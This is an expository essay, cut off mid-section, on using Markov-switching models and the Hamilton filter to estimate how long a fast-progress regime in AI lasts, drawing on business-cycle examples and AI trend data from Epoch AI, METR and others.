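# Estimating how long a fast-progress regime lasts with Markov-switching models

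## What a Markov-switching model says about how long a regime lasts

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend the recent rate of improvement forward, so they depend on a usually unstated assumption about how long that rate will last. Markov-switching models are a standard statistical tool for estimating such durations. They describe a time series, such as quarterly economic growth, that moves at random between a few patterns of behaviour, called regimes. One unbroken stay in a regime is a spell. The analyst estimates from the data the chance that a spell ends in the next period, then uses it to calculate the average length of a spell.

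The fast pace belongs to the deep-learning era, in which many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data have produced most of the advances in AI. The era's usual starting date is 2012, when AlexNet, a network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Much of the field then adopted the same methods.

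Nobody appears to have published a Markov-switching model fitted to any series of AI progress, so any figure for how long a fast-progress regime in AI lasts is a calculation that is only as good as its assumptions. The method is mainly used in macroeconomics, and the US business cycle is the best example of how it works.

### The two-state model

Hamilton (1989) modelled the growth of US output as a series with occasional abrupt shifts in its average rate, and found that a shift from positive to negative growth is a recurrent feature of the business cycle. The simplest version of the idea, with which Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, introduces the subject, has two states. Let y_t be the growth of gross domestic product (GDP) in quarter t, and let s_t be the state of the economy, 1 for expansion and 2 for recession. Then

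y_t = m_{s_t} + ε_t

where m_1 is average growth in an expansion, m_2 is average growth in a recession, and ε_t is random noise with mean zero. The second half of the model is a rule for the state:

Prob(s_t = j, given s_{t−1} = i and everything earlier) = p_ij

The regime follows a Markov chain, which means the chance of moving to state j depends only on the present state. p_11 is the chance that an expansion continues into the next quarter, and p_22 is the chance that a recession does.

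In the postwar United States, GDP growth averages about 4.5% a year in expansions and −1.2% in recessions. The noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which is large relative to the 5.7-point gap between those averages. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* (Chauvet and Hamilton, 2005) counts 45 recession quarters between 1947 and 2004, and GDP rose in 15 of them. A single quarter's growth doesn't show which state the economy is in, so the analyst has to infer it from a series of quarters.

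To apply the model to AI, let y_t be the growth of some measure of AI capability, with a fast state and a slow one. Let p be the probability that the fast state continues into the next period, and let q = 1 − p be the exit probability, the chance that it ends. In the model, the distribution of the fast regime's duration depends only on q. The gap between fast and slow growth affects how well q can be estimated, but it isn't part of the duration formula.

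### Random changes of state and fixed break dates

A simpler way to model a series that speeds up is to choose a break date and fit one average before it and another after it. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, grants that this might fix the forecasts but finds it unsatisfactory as an account of where the data came from. Taken literally, a fixed break date means that the change was certain and that anyone could have foreseen it from the first observation. Nobody believes that about a recession, and nobody in 2005 could have predicted the date of AlexNet. The change must have come from forces that people could only partly predict, so a complete model has to assign it a probability, and the two-state chain is the simplest model that does.

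A model with one fixed break in 2012 has an average for the years since 2012 but no rule for when the next break comes. Extending it forward assumes, without argument, that the regime never ends. Hamilton raises the same difficulty in his later survey. Statistical methods can estimate when a series' past breaks most probably occurred, but the forecaster must still decide how to handle future ones. One proposal he reports is to estimate the model over a limited recent window and watch for signs that it is time to switch to a new model. That may be a good way to react to the end of a regime, but it doesn't estimate when the end will come. He adds that fixed breaks ignore the fact that some regimes recur, so the lengths of past recessions, for example, are not used as evidence about the next one.

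Models in which the analyst supplies the regime dates by hand also fit much worse than models that estimate the dates, unless the analyst happens to know how the data arose. Song and Woźniak (2020) report this in *Markov Switching*, a survey of this family of models.

A permanent shift corresponds to p = 1 in the Markov chain, so the exit probability is zero and the expected duration is infinite. Hamilton treats this as a special case that an analyst should have a reason for choosing. Recessions and financial crises end, and even where a regime reflects a new monetary or fiscal policy, he thinks it prudent to allow that the policy may change back.

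In a change-point model, the series passes through its regimes in order and never returns to an old one, and Song and Woźniak point out that it never leaves the last one. If the last regime is the present one, the model assumes that it is permanent, so its permanence can't count as a finding. The assumption has some appeal for AI, since researchers are not going to forget how to train neural networks. But a permanent change of method does not imply a permanent rate of growth. The fast regime could give way to a faster one, or to a slower one unlike any seen before.

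The two-state model has an opposite weakness, because the series can leave the fast regime only by returning to the old slow one. This doesn't affect the duration calculation, which uses the probability of leaving the fast regime, whatever regime comes next.

### From the exit probability to a length of time

Suppose the series is in the fast regime now. It is there next period with probability p, there for the next two periods with probability p × p, and so on:

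P(at least h more periods) = p^h

A spell lasts exactly k periods if it continues k − 1 times, each with survival probability p, and then stops, with probability q. This has probability p^(k−1) × q, so spell lengths follow a geometric distribution. *Explicit-Duration Markov Switching Models* (Chiappa, 2014) shows that every standard Markov-switching model implies this distribution, whether or not the analyst considered spell lengths.

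The mean follows from a small argument. Call it D. Every spell lasts at least one period. With probability p it goes on to a second, and from there the expected number of periods is D again, because the chain takes no account of how it got there. So D = 1 + pD, which gives

D = 1/(1 − p) = 1/q

The same expression also appears outside economics. *Markov Switching Model for Driver Behavior Prediction* (2021) gives it for regimes of driving behaviour, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), a paper on statistical prediction, gives it under the name "dwell time". The expression includes the current period, so the average number of further periods is 1/q − 1.

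The median duration is the h at which p^h falls to one half, or ln 0.5 / ln p. The standard deviation is √(1 − q)/q. When q is small, the square root is close to 1, so the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. A forecast of the duration is therefore imprecise even when the analyst knows q exactly.

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. By its dates, Chauvet and Hamilton found that 173 of the 183 expansion quarters between 1947 and early 2004, or 95%, were followed by another quarter of expansion. Of the 45 recession quarters, 35, or 78%, were followed by another quarter of recession. With p = 0.95, an expansion lasts 1/0.05 = 20 quarters on average, or five years. The standard deviation is 19.5 quarters, and the median is only 13.5 because a few very long expansions pull the mean up. An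 expansion has about a 36% chance of lasting at least 20 more quarters, so a forecast of another five years based on the mean will be too optimistic nearly two times in three.

These are the same quantities for four staying probabilities, with lengths in quarters:

| Staying probability p | Where it comes from | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Chance of 4 more quarters | Chance of 20 more quarters |
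|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Recessions, NBER dates | 4.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.92 | Expansions, GDP data alone | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.0 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.95 | Expansions, NBER dates | 20 | 13.5 | 19.5 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.99 | For comparison | 100 | 69 | 99.5 | 96% | 82% |

The second and third rows use two values of p that Hamilton reports. The 0.95 comes from the NBER's dates, and the 0.92 comes from fitting the model to GDP growth without using those dates. He calls the two sets of estimates very similar, and they are as descriptions of the business cycle. But they imply very different mean durations, 20 quarters and 12.5, because 1/q magnifies small differences when q is near zero. Rounding alone changes the mean noticeably, since ten exits in 183 quarters is an exit probability of 0.0546, which gives 18.3 quarters rather than 20. This sensitivity is mild with ten exits on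 record and severe with one or two.

The expected duration also depends on the length of the model's period. Survival probabilities multiply, so a quarterly p of 0.95 corresponds to a yearly p of 0.95^4, or 0.81, and a yearly exit probability of 0.19. The reciprocal of that is 5.4 years, slightly more than the quarterly model's 20 quarters, or 5 years, because a yearly model counts the year of exit as a whole year. The difference is too small to matter here, but it grows when spells are short relative to the period, so yearly data on a fast-moving field call for care.

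### No memory

In the model, a spell's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last. If a spell has lasted a periods beyond some starting point, the probability that it lasts h more is p^(a+h) / p^a = p^h, which doesn't depend on a. The expected time left is therefore 1/q at every age. If p is 0.95, an expansion that began last quarter and one that began ten years ago both have an average of 20 quarters left.

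If, for illustration, the fast regime in AI has a 10% chance (q) of ending in any given year, its mean length is 10 years, its median length is 6.6 years, and its chance of lasting at least five more years is 59%. These figures are the same in 2026 as they were in 2013, and they don't depend on whether the regime began in 2012 or several years later. This assumes that q is known to be 10%. If q has to be estimated, a long spell is evidence that q is small.

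The US record allows a rough check on whether the absence of memory is realistic. In the NBER's table of business cycles, the average postwar expansion from 1945 to 2009 lasted 59 months, just under 20 quarters. This agrees well with 1/q, but it is hardly an independent test, since most of the same expansions were used to estimate p. The spread of lengths is a better test. A geometric distribution with a mean of about 59 months has a standard deviation only slightly smaller than its mean, but the eleven expansions, which lasted from 12 to 120 months, have a standard deviation of about 35 months. Their lengths vary less than a process without memory would tend to produce.

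The lack of short expansions also seems odd, since one quarter is the most likely length under the geometric distribution, yet none of the eleven was shorter than four. Neither this nor the small spread in lengths is strong evidence against the model. With p = 0.95, all eleven expansions would last at least four quarters about 18% of the time by chance, and small samples from a skewed distribution usually understate its spread.

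In *Duration Dependence in US Expansions*, Portier and Beaudry estimate the probability of a recession within the next year or two, given the age of the expansion. They find considerable evidence that this probability depends on age, and that the effect is economically significant. They write that economists commonly accept the opposite, that the chance of an expansion ending soon does not depend on how long it has lasted.

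The main reason to keep q constant is that, as Hamilton observes, series often contain few transitions between regimes, which makes a changing transition probability hard to estimate accurately. In his 2016 survey, he counts 11 postwar US recessions and warns that a detailed description of how the economy enters and leaves them could easily overfit. A record of AI progress with one or two changes of state has far fewer transitions, so the calculation has to start with a constant exit probability.

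## Choosing a measure of AI progress and deciding what counts as a regime

In the two-state model, y_t can be the growth of anything measured at regular intervals. AI has no agreed measure of progress and no committee to date its regimes, whereas the US economy has GDP and a committee that dates its recessions. The usual candidates for AI are training compute, scores on tests of ability, and counts of papers or patents. They imply different start dates for the fast regime, and one of them gives some reason to doubt that a fast regime exists.

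### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, which found that the compute behind milestone models doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every 6 months from 2010 to 2022. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites a later estimate by Sevilla and Roldán, which also has compute doubling every six months over the preceding decade. Of all AI series, training compute shows the clearest shift from a slow state to a fast one, although the break comes in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

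Sevilla and colleagues also found a separate trend among the largest models, which started in late 2015 at 100 to 1,000 times the existing trend but grew more slowly, doubling every 10 months. An analyst who follows only the largest models would see a jump in 2015 and slower growth after it, while one who follows all milestone models would see a steady fast regime.

Compute is an input to progress, so a regime in compute need not be a regime in what AI systems can do. Growth in compute may slow when training runs stop getting longer, because longer runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates from 38 large language models that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, because better hardware and algorithms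 arrive while the developer waits. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

By a rough calculation, if runs stopped getting longer and developers did nothing to compensate, fourfold yearly growth would fall to about 2.9-fold (4 divided by 1.4), and the doubling time would rise from 6 months to about 8. Epoch notes that developers could respond by using more chips. An 8-month doubling time is still less than half the 18 months seen before 2010, so a two-state model with that older pace as its slow state would probably not count the slowdown as an exit from the fast regime.

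### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but its analysis uses only the 17 that set a new record. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and tries 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint. The date with the smallest squared error is 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. The 90% interval is March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

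A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using criteria that penalise the extra parameters. These criteria still favoured the broken line, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. This is moderate evidence, and means that the data were about six times as likely under the broken line as under the straight one. Epoch did not compare the broken line with a smooth curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, its paper introducing the method behind the index, acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows.

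Epoch made that comparison in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four series and measured how well each curve predicted the next six months. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed acceleration. The curve that did best across these three used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and another for all other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The fourth series came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

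The smooth curves fit well, which is a problem for any estimate of duration. If progress speeds up gradually, no regime began in 2024, but a two-state model will still put the recent quarters in a fast state because it can only classify quarters as slow or fast. The best-fitting curve separates reasoning models from other models, and this split doesn't match a regime either. Developers released both kinds between September 2024 and February 2025, whereas a Markov chain allows only one state per period. In Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026, the record has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among the others.

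A quarterly version of the index provides little data to fit. Each quarter's gain is the best score in those data at the end of the quarter minus the best score at the end of the previous quarter. From the second quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2026, the gains are 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 3.5, 6.6, 6.0, 2.0, 2.9, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points. That is 13 observations, compared with the 228 quarters of US data that Chauvet and Hamilton had. Recent models' scores have 90% intervals about five or six points wide, which is wider than most of the quarterly gains.

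The four slow quarters at the start are the year in which almost no model beat OpenAI's GPT-4. Progress before GPT-4 looks faster. In Epoch's extended data, the record score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about 13 points a year, which is close to the pace since 2024. A two-state model might well classify the whole series as fast, then slow, then fast again, with one completed fast spell that ended in March 2023. This reading is fragile because the early scores rest on few benchmarks and have very wide intervals. But Epoch's pre-2024 line, at 8 points a year, averages a quick rise and a flat year, and the number of exits from the fast regime depends on whether the analyst averages them.

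### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task that a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each model relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the fitted chance is one half. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The record starts in 2019, and METR fits an exponential trend to it, so progress is usually summarised as a doubling time.

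That doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures for its original set of 170 tasks and for an enlarged set of 228:

| First year of the fit | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth appears to have sped up in both columns, but either a single break or a gradual acceleration would produce this pattern. Estimates of the break date also differ. Epoch put it in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't have started the change, because OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, more than six months later.

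The difference between the columns comes mostly from the measurement. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, and human experts had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. At 89 days per doubling, that interval spans about six months of progress. Models tested on the same tasks share some of the error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than the interval suggests.

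METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates have become more sensitive to analytical choices as the best models approach the limit of the task suite. Fixing one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. The 89-day figure predates the fix, so a corrected figure would probably be somewhat longer. Since May 2026, the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

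The warning matters for estimating duration because a test with too few hard tasks can make the series flatten even while AI models keep improving. An analyst who fitted a switching model to horizons beyond 16 hours could mistake the test's limit for the end of the fast regime. Until METR has harder tasks, its series is much better for dating the start of a fast regime than for detecting its end.

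### Papers, patents and the case for constant growth

Douglas and Verstyuk find that the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, and that many measures of progress show roughly constant exponential growth over long periods. If they are right, there may be no switch to model, and a Markov-switching fit would split one trend arbitrarily in two.

They support this with a production function, the formula economists use to relate inputs to output:

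Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output such as papers or benchmark progress, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a productivity constant. α is assumed to be about 0.2, based on the share of research organisations' spending that does not go to pay. With L fixed, output doubles when K has doubled five times. Computing power for a given cost doubles about every two years, so output doubles about every ten years. The formula has only one free parameter for each series, and it tracks the long record reasonably well.

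It does less well on recent progress, as Douglas and Verstyuk point out. Benchmark measures, including an index they built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, double every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown equally fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has taken a growing share of all computing. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. They also say their formula would fit most of the output series better if K had grown as fast since 2010 as the training compute in Sevilla's data.

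With α at 0.2 and a fixed number of researchers, output doubles every 7.5 years if compute doubles every 18 months. If compute doubles every 6 months, output doubles every 2.5 years, which is about the rate seen on the benchmarks. This calculation is crude because it uses the compute in one milestone model in place of the whole field's stock, but it shows that growth can change even when the formula stays the same. If the formula is right, the regime change is in compute, and an analyst has to estimate how long compute will keep growing quickly.

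The count of papers fits constant growth better than other measures do, and it has continued to double about every ten years. But it may be a poor measure of progress, since it counts the AlexNet paper the same as a paper on a minor variation of it. The series also has few observations for the period it covers, with one per decade before 2000 and one per year after, or 26 in all.

### Levels, logs and growth rates

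Whether a model detects a fast regime can depend on whether the data are in raw units or logarithms. Suppose METR's time horizon had doubled steadily every 196 days since 2019. It would grow 3.6-fold each year, so each year's gain in minutes would be 3.6 times the previous year's. A two-state model of the gains in minutes would put the latest year or two in a fast regime, while the same model applied to logarithms would estimate one constant rate. METR justifies its exponential trend by saying that it fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and an exponential trend is a straight line on a log scale. Logs are therefore the natural choice for horizons and for compute.

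Percentage growth is the wrong measure for the ECI because the index's zero point is arbitrary. A steady gain of 14 points a year is 10.2% growth from a score of 137 but 8.6% from a score of 162, so percentage growth shows a slowdown even though the yearly gain is constant. The change in points avoids this problem, but it assumes that a point means the same amount of progress at every level, and only the statistical model behind the index supports that assumption. A different scale could rank every AI model in the same order and still remove the 2024 break.

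The same test results can give very different speeds depending on the measure. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers rated AI output on thousands of tasks from the labour market, finds that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 2.7 months. However, it treats the change in success rates as the better measure of speed. If success barely depends on task length, the fitted curve of success against length is almost flat, so a tiny rise in success rates greatly increases the length at which AI succeeds 50% of the time. In the extreme case, the doubling time is very short even though AI completes hardly any more tasks than before.

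Developers release models at irregular intervals, but a Markov-switching model needs regularly spaced data. Epoch tried carrying the best score forward until the next record, and also drawing a straight line between records, and its broad conclusions held either way. The choice matters more for the exit probability, q. Carrying the score forward produces runs of zero growth broken by jumps, which a model can fit as rapid switching between regimes. Drawing straight lines makes growth identical in every period between two records, which raises the estimated chance of staying in a regime. Since the expected duration is 1/q, the first method can make the estimate too short and the second can make it too long. Quarterly data without interpolation are a reasonable compromise, though they leave very few observations.

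### Models of AI's waves

Engineers call a Markov-switching model a hidden Markov model, and no published fit to an AI series has come to light under that name either, though one may exist in a literature that is hard to search. The nearest relative describes AI's history as a sum of S-shaped curves. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fit such a sum to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. Each wave i contributes

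a_i / (1 + exp(−(t − m_i)/w_i))

where a_i is its ceiling, m_i is the date at which it grows fastest and w_i is its width. They place the fastest point of the current wave around 2024 and expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies S-shaped curves to recent models, with a second wave that starts with reasoning models in September 2024, and concludes that growth will level off without new breakthroughs.

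These papers give the current regime an end date, which a Markov-switching model never does. But every S-shaped wave must flatten, so the choice of curve guarantees an end and the data affect only its estimated date. METR declines to fit such a curve to its horizons because it has seen no slowdown and because small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The fits are better evidence about the two finished waves than about the one in progress.

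### Three definitions of the fast regime

The series support three definitions of the current regime. It could be the whole deep-learning era, the period since progress accelerated in 2024, or the latest of three AI booms. The first two booms ended in "AI winters", periods of technical disappointment and reduced funding, which Douglas and Verstyuk date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. By those dates, the second boom lasted 7 years, and the first lasted 18 if it began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field's founders met.

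| Fast regime | Start | Years elapsed by October 2026 | Completed fast spells | Exits seen | Fast years in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning era | 2012 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Acceleration | April 2024 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Latest of three booms | 2012 | 14 | 2 (1956–1974, 1980–1987) | 2 | 39 |

The deep-learning era has the best support from compute data, although those data would move its start to 2010. The ECI and METR data support the acceleration, but its start is uncertain by many months, and there is a real possibility that no break took place. Only the three-boom definition includes fast spells that have ended, which makes it attractive for estimating an exit probability, but its dates are the least certain. Some accounts end the second winter in 1993, which would make the current boom 33 years old. Some add another winter in the early 2000s, which would bring the number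 of completed spells to three.

Sevilla's compute data show a single trend through both winters, with a doubling time of 18 months. Douglas and Verstyuk say that the winters do not stand out in their framework either, but with only one observation per decade before 2000, a winter from 1974 to 1980 would hardly show up. The booms may still be real swings in funding and confidence, in which case their lengths are evidence about how long enthusiasm lasts, not about the rate of technical progress.

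The first two definitions also conflict. If the pace changed in both 2012 and 2024, the regime that began in 2012 ended after about 12 years because progress got faster, so the first row of the table should have one completed spell and one exit. An analyst who keeps the zero in that row is treating the 2024 acceleration as variation within a regime, and then has to use that regime's average growth rate too. Forecasters can easily mix the two definitions by combining the 89-day doubling time from the period since 2024 with the 14-year track record from the era since 2012, even though the faster rate has lasted only two and a half years.

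## Fitting the model and checking that there are two regimes

The analyst has to infer from noisy growth figures both which periods were fast and how likely the fast state is to end. Dating the regimes requires a rough idea of how persistent they are, and vice versa. The standard approach starts by treating the parameters as known and inferring which state each period was in.

### The Hamilton filter

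The calculation that does this, the Hamilton filter, goes through the data one period at a time. Let f be the chance that the series was in the fast state last period, given the data up to then. As before, p is the chance that the fast state continues. Let r be the chance that the slow state ends. Each new observation y then takes four steps:

1. Predict the state. Before looking at y, the chance of being in the fast state is a = p × f + r × (1 − f).
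2. Weigh the prediction by how well each state explains y. This gives a × d_fast(y) for the fast state and (1 − a) × d_slow(y) for the slow one, where d is the height of that state's bell curve at y.
3. Update. The new chance of being in the fast state is the fast product divided by the sum of the two products.
4. Collect the likelihood. The sum in step 3 is the probability density of y given all earlier data, so the analyst keeps its logarithm.

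Suppose growth averages 1 in the slow state and 3 in the fast state, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each state continues with probability 0.9. The chance of being in the fast state is 0.1 at the start, so the predicted chance for the first period is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The first observation is 1.4, which has a density of 0.368 in the slow state and 0.111 in the fast state. Multiplying each density by the predicted chance of its state gives 0.82 × 0.368 = 0.302 and 0.18 × 0.111 = 0.020, which add up to 0.322. The updated chance of being in the fast state is 0.020/0.322, or 0.06.

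The next two observations are 2.8 and 3.2:

| Period | Observation | Predicted chance of fast | Height of slow curve | Height of fast curve | Likelihood | Updated chance of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.368 | 0.111 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 0.079 | 0.391 | 0.126 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.035 | 0.391 | 0.203 | 0.91 |

The second observation is five times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one, but the filtered probability of the fast state is still slightly under one half because a switch was improbable beforehand. The fast state becomes clearly more likely only after another high reading. Filters therefore tend to detect real switches late.

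The three likelihoods multiply to 0.0082, which has a logarithm of −4.80. To estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, the analyst repeats this calculation with other averages, noise levels and transition probabilities and keeps the values that give the highest log-likelihood. The filter makes this practical because its likelihood already covers every possible sequence of states. Without it, the analyst would have to add up 8,192 sequences for 13 quarters of data and more than 10^68 for 228 quarters.

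Hamilton lists three options for the starting chance: the long-run share of time the series spends in each state, one half, or a value estimated with the other parameters. In the example, the first two both give 0.5, and the updated chances become 0.23, 0.66 and 0.95. These nearly match the earlier run by the third period, but the starting value may still matter in a series of only a dozen observations.

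### Smoothing

The filter judges each period with the data available at the time. Once later data are in, the analyst can go back and revise. The revision runs backwards from the last period, where the filtered and smoothed chances are the same. If s is the smoothed chance of being fast in the next period and a is the chance that the filter had predicted for that period, then

smoothed chance now = f × [p × s/a + q × (1 − s)/(1 − a)]

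where f is this period's filtered chance. The ratio s/a is above 1 if the next period turned out to be more likely fast than the filter had predicted, and this raises the chance that the present period was already fast.

In the example, the smoothed chances are 0.30, 0.81 and 0.91, compared with filtered chances of 0.06, 0.47 and 0.91. The third observation removes most of the doubt about the second period. A date for the start of a fast regime should come from smoothed chances, since they use all the evidence. But the latest period, which matters most for judging whether the regime is still going, has no later data. Hamilton has published a recession probability for the US economy every quarter since 2005, and he waits one quarter before judging each quarter so that he can smooth the estimate by one step.

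### Estimating the transition probabilities

The EM algorithm, short for expectation-maximisation, alternates between the two inferences. It computes smoothed chances with the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters with those chances as weights, and repeats until the numbers settle. For the exit probability of the fast state, the update is

new q = (expected number of moves from fast to slow) / (expected number of periods in the fast state)

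The denominator excludes the last period because the period after it hasn't been observed. For each pair of neighbouring periods, the analyst computes the probability, given all the data, that the series was fast in the earlier one and slow in the later one. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of moves from fast to slow.

In the three-period example, the expected number of moves from fast to slow is 0.0095 and the expected number of fast periods is 1.12, so a single update lowers q from 0.10 to 0.0085. This raises the expected duration of the fast regime, 1/q, from 10 periods to 118, based on only two high readings with no fall after them. The same update raises the probability of leaving the slow regime from 0.10 to 0.69, because the series probably left it after one or two periods.

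In this formula, only a move out of the fast state adds to the numerator, while each period of staying in it adds only to the denominator and so lowers the estimate of q. If the states were known, with m exits and n periods of staying, the log-likelihood would be m ln q + n ln(1 − q), and its slope would be m/q − n/(1 − q). At q = 0.1, one exit raises the slope nine times as much as one period of staying lowers it. With no exits, the slope is negative everywhere, so the best estimate is zero. Periods in the slow state do not enter the expression, so adding decades of slow growth before 2012 to an AI series gives no direct information about how long fast regimes last.

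In practice the states are uncertain, so a weak quarter during a fast spell may count as, say, a fifth of an exit. The estimate of q can therefore be well above zero even without a clear exit. Such an estimate depends on how much noise the model allows, because with a larger allowance the same weak quarter would count as noise.

The Gibbs sampler is the Bayesian counterpart. It treats the parameters and the sequence of states as unknowns with probability distributions, and draws each in turn given the latest draw of the other. For the transition probabilities, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which for two states is the beta distribution. The analyst describes it with two numbers that act like counts from imaginary earlier data, one for exits and one for stays. Given a drawn sequence of states, the sampler adds the exits and stays in that sequence to the prior counts and draws a new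 q from the result, with mean

(prior exits + exits) / (prior exits + prior stays + exits + stays)

A prior equivalent to having seen 1 exit and 9 stays gives q, the probability of leaving the regime, a mean of 0.10. Nine further stays lower the mean to 1/19, or 0.053, while eight stays and one exit give 2/19, or 0.105. Here too, only an exit can raise the estimate of q, but the prior keeps it above zero. Hamilton suggests discarding the first million or so simulated draws and keeping the next million.

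### Why the ordinary test fails

A two-state model always fits at least as well as a model with a single average, so the analyst needs to know whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. The usual tool, the likelihood-ratio test, compares twice the gain in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution, but that distribution is wrong here.

If there is only one regime, the two averages are equal and the transition probabilities have no meaning, so every value of q gives the same fit. Both states explain every observation equally well, so the data never change the predicted chances of being in each state, and the EM update returns whatever q the analyst started with. The estimate of q doesn't converge as the data grow. The fitting procedure also searches all the transition probabilities for the split of the noise that looks most like two regimes, so large gains in fit turn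 up more often than the chi-squared distribution predicts.

Small gaps between the two regimes' averages are very hard to detect, because moving equal averages slightly apart while keeping the overall average the same hardly changes the likelihood. In an ordinary problem, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as much data. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2018), in *Testing the Number of Regimes in Markov Regime Switching Models*, derive rates which imply that it takes 16 times as much when regimes are persistent, and 256 times as much in the worst case, where knowing the state in one period is almost no help in predicting the state in the next.

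In 1992, Bruce Hansen derived an upper bound for the distribution of the likelihood ratio, which gives a cautious replacement test. René Garcia studied the distribution itself in 1998. Hamilton warns that both procedures can be quite involved if the model is at all complicated.

Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger proposed a test in 2014 that requires fitting only the model without switching. The analyst computes how the log-likelihood of each observation responds to small changes in the parameters, and combines these responses into a statistic that depends on an assumed persistence of the hidden state. The analyst then finds the largest value of the statistic over a range of persistences, such as 0.2 to 0.8. To see whether this maximum is unusual, the analyst simulates many series without switching and computes the same maximum for each.

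When only the average switches, the statistic is large if above-average periods tend to follow other above-average periods. Two persistent regimes produce this pattern, but so does a smooth acceleration, because the early periods all fall below the overall average and the late ones above it. A series of AI progress could therefore pass this test for regime changes without containing any.

Kasahara and Shimotsu worked out the large-sample distribution of the likelihood ratio itself, for any number of regimes against one more, and showed that a bootstrap reproduces it. The bootstrap is simple to describe:

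1. Fit the model with the smaller number of regimes and the model with one more, and record the likelihood ratio.
2. Simulate many artificial series from the smaller model, each as long as the real one.
3. Fit both models to every artificial series and record each likelihood ratio.
4. Count how often the artificial ratios exceed the real one. That share is the p-value.

In Kasahara and Shimotsu's simulations, with series of 200 and 500 observations, the test wrongly rejected the model with fewer regimes about as often as intended. They then applied it to 220 quarters of growth in US GDP per head, from 1960 to 2014. Assuming the same noise in every regime, the test selected four regimes, the Akaike information criterion three and the Bayesian information criterion one. Both criteria reward fit and penalise extra parameters, but as far as Kasahara and Shimotsu know, nobody has proved that either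 finds the right number of regimes even with unlimited data. The three methods disagreed even with 55 years of quarterly data, so a few years of AI data are unlikely to settle how many regimes there are.

### Boldin's check of Hamilton's model

Even when two regimes exist, the best-fitting pair may not be the one the analyst expected. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted Hamilton's 1989 model of US output to revised data. Hamilton had used gross national product (GNP) from 1952 to 1984 and let each quarter's deviation from its regime's average depend on the deviations in the previous four quarters.

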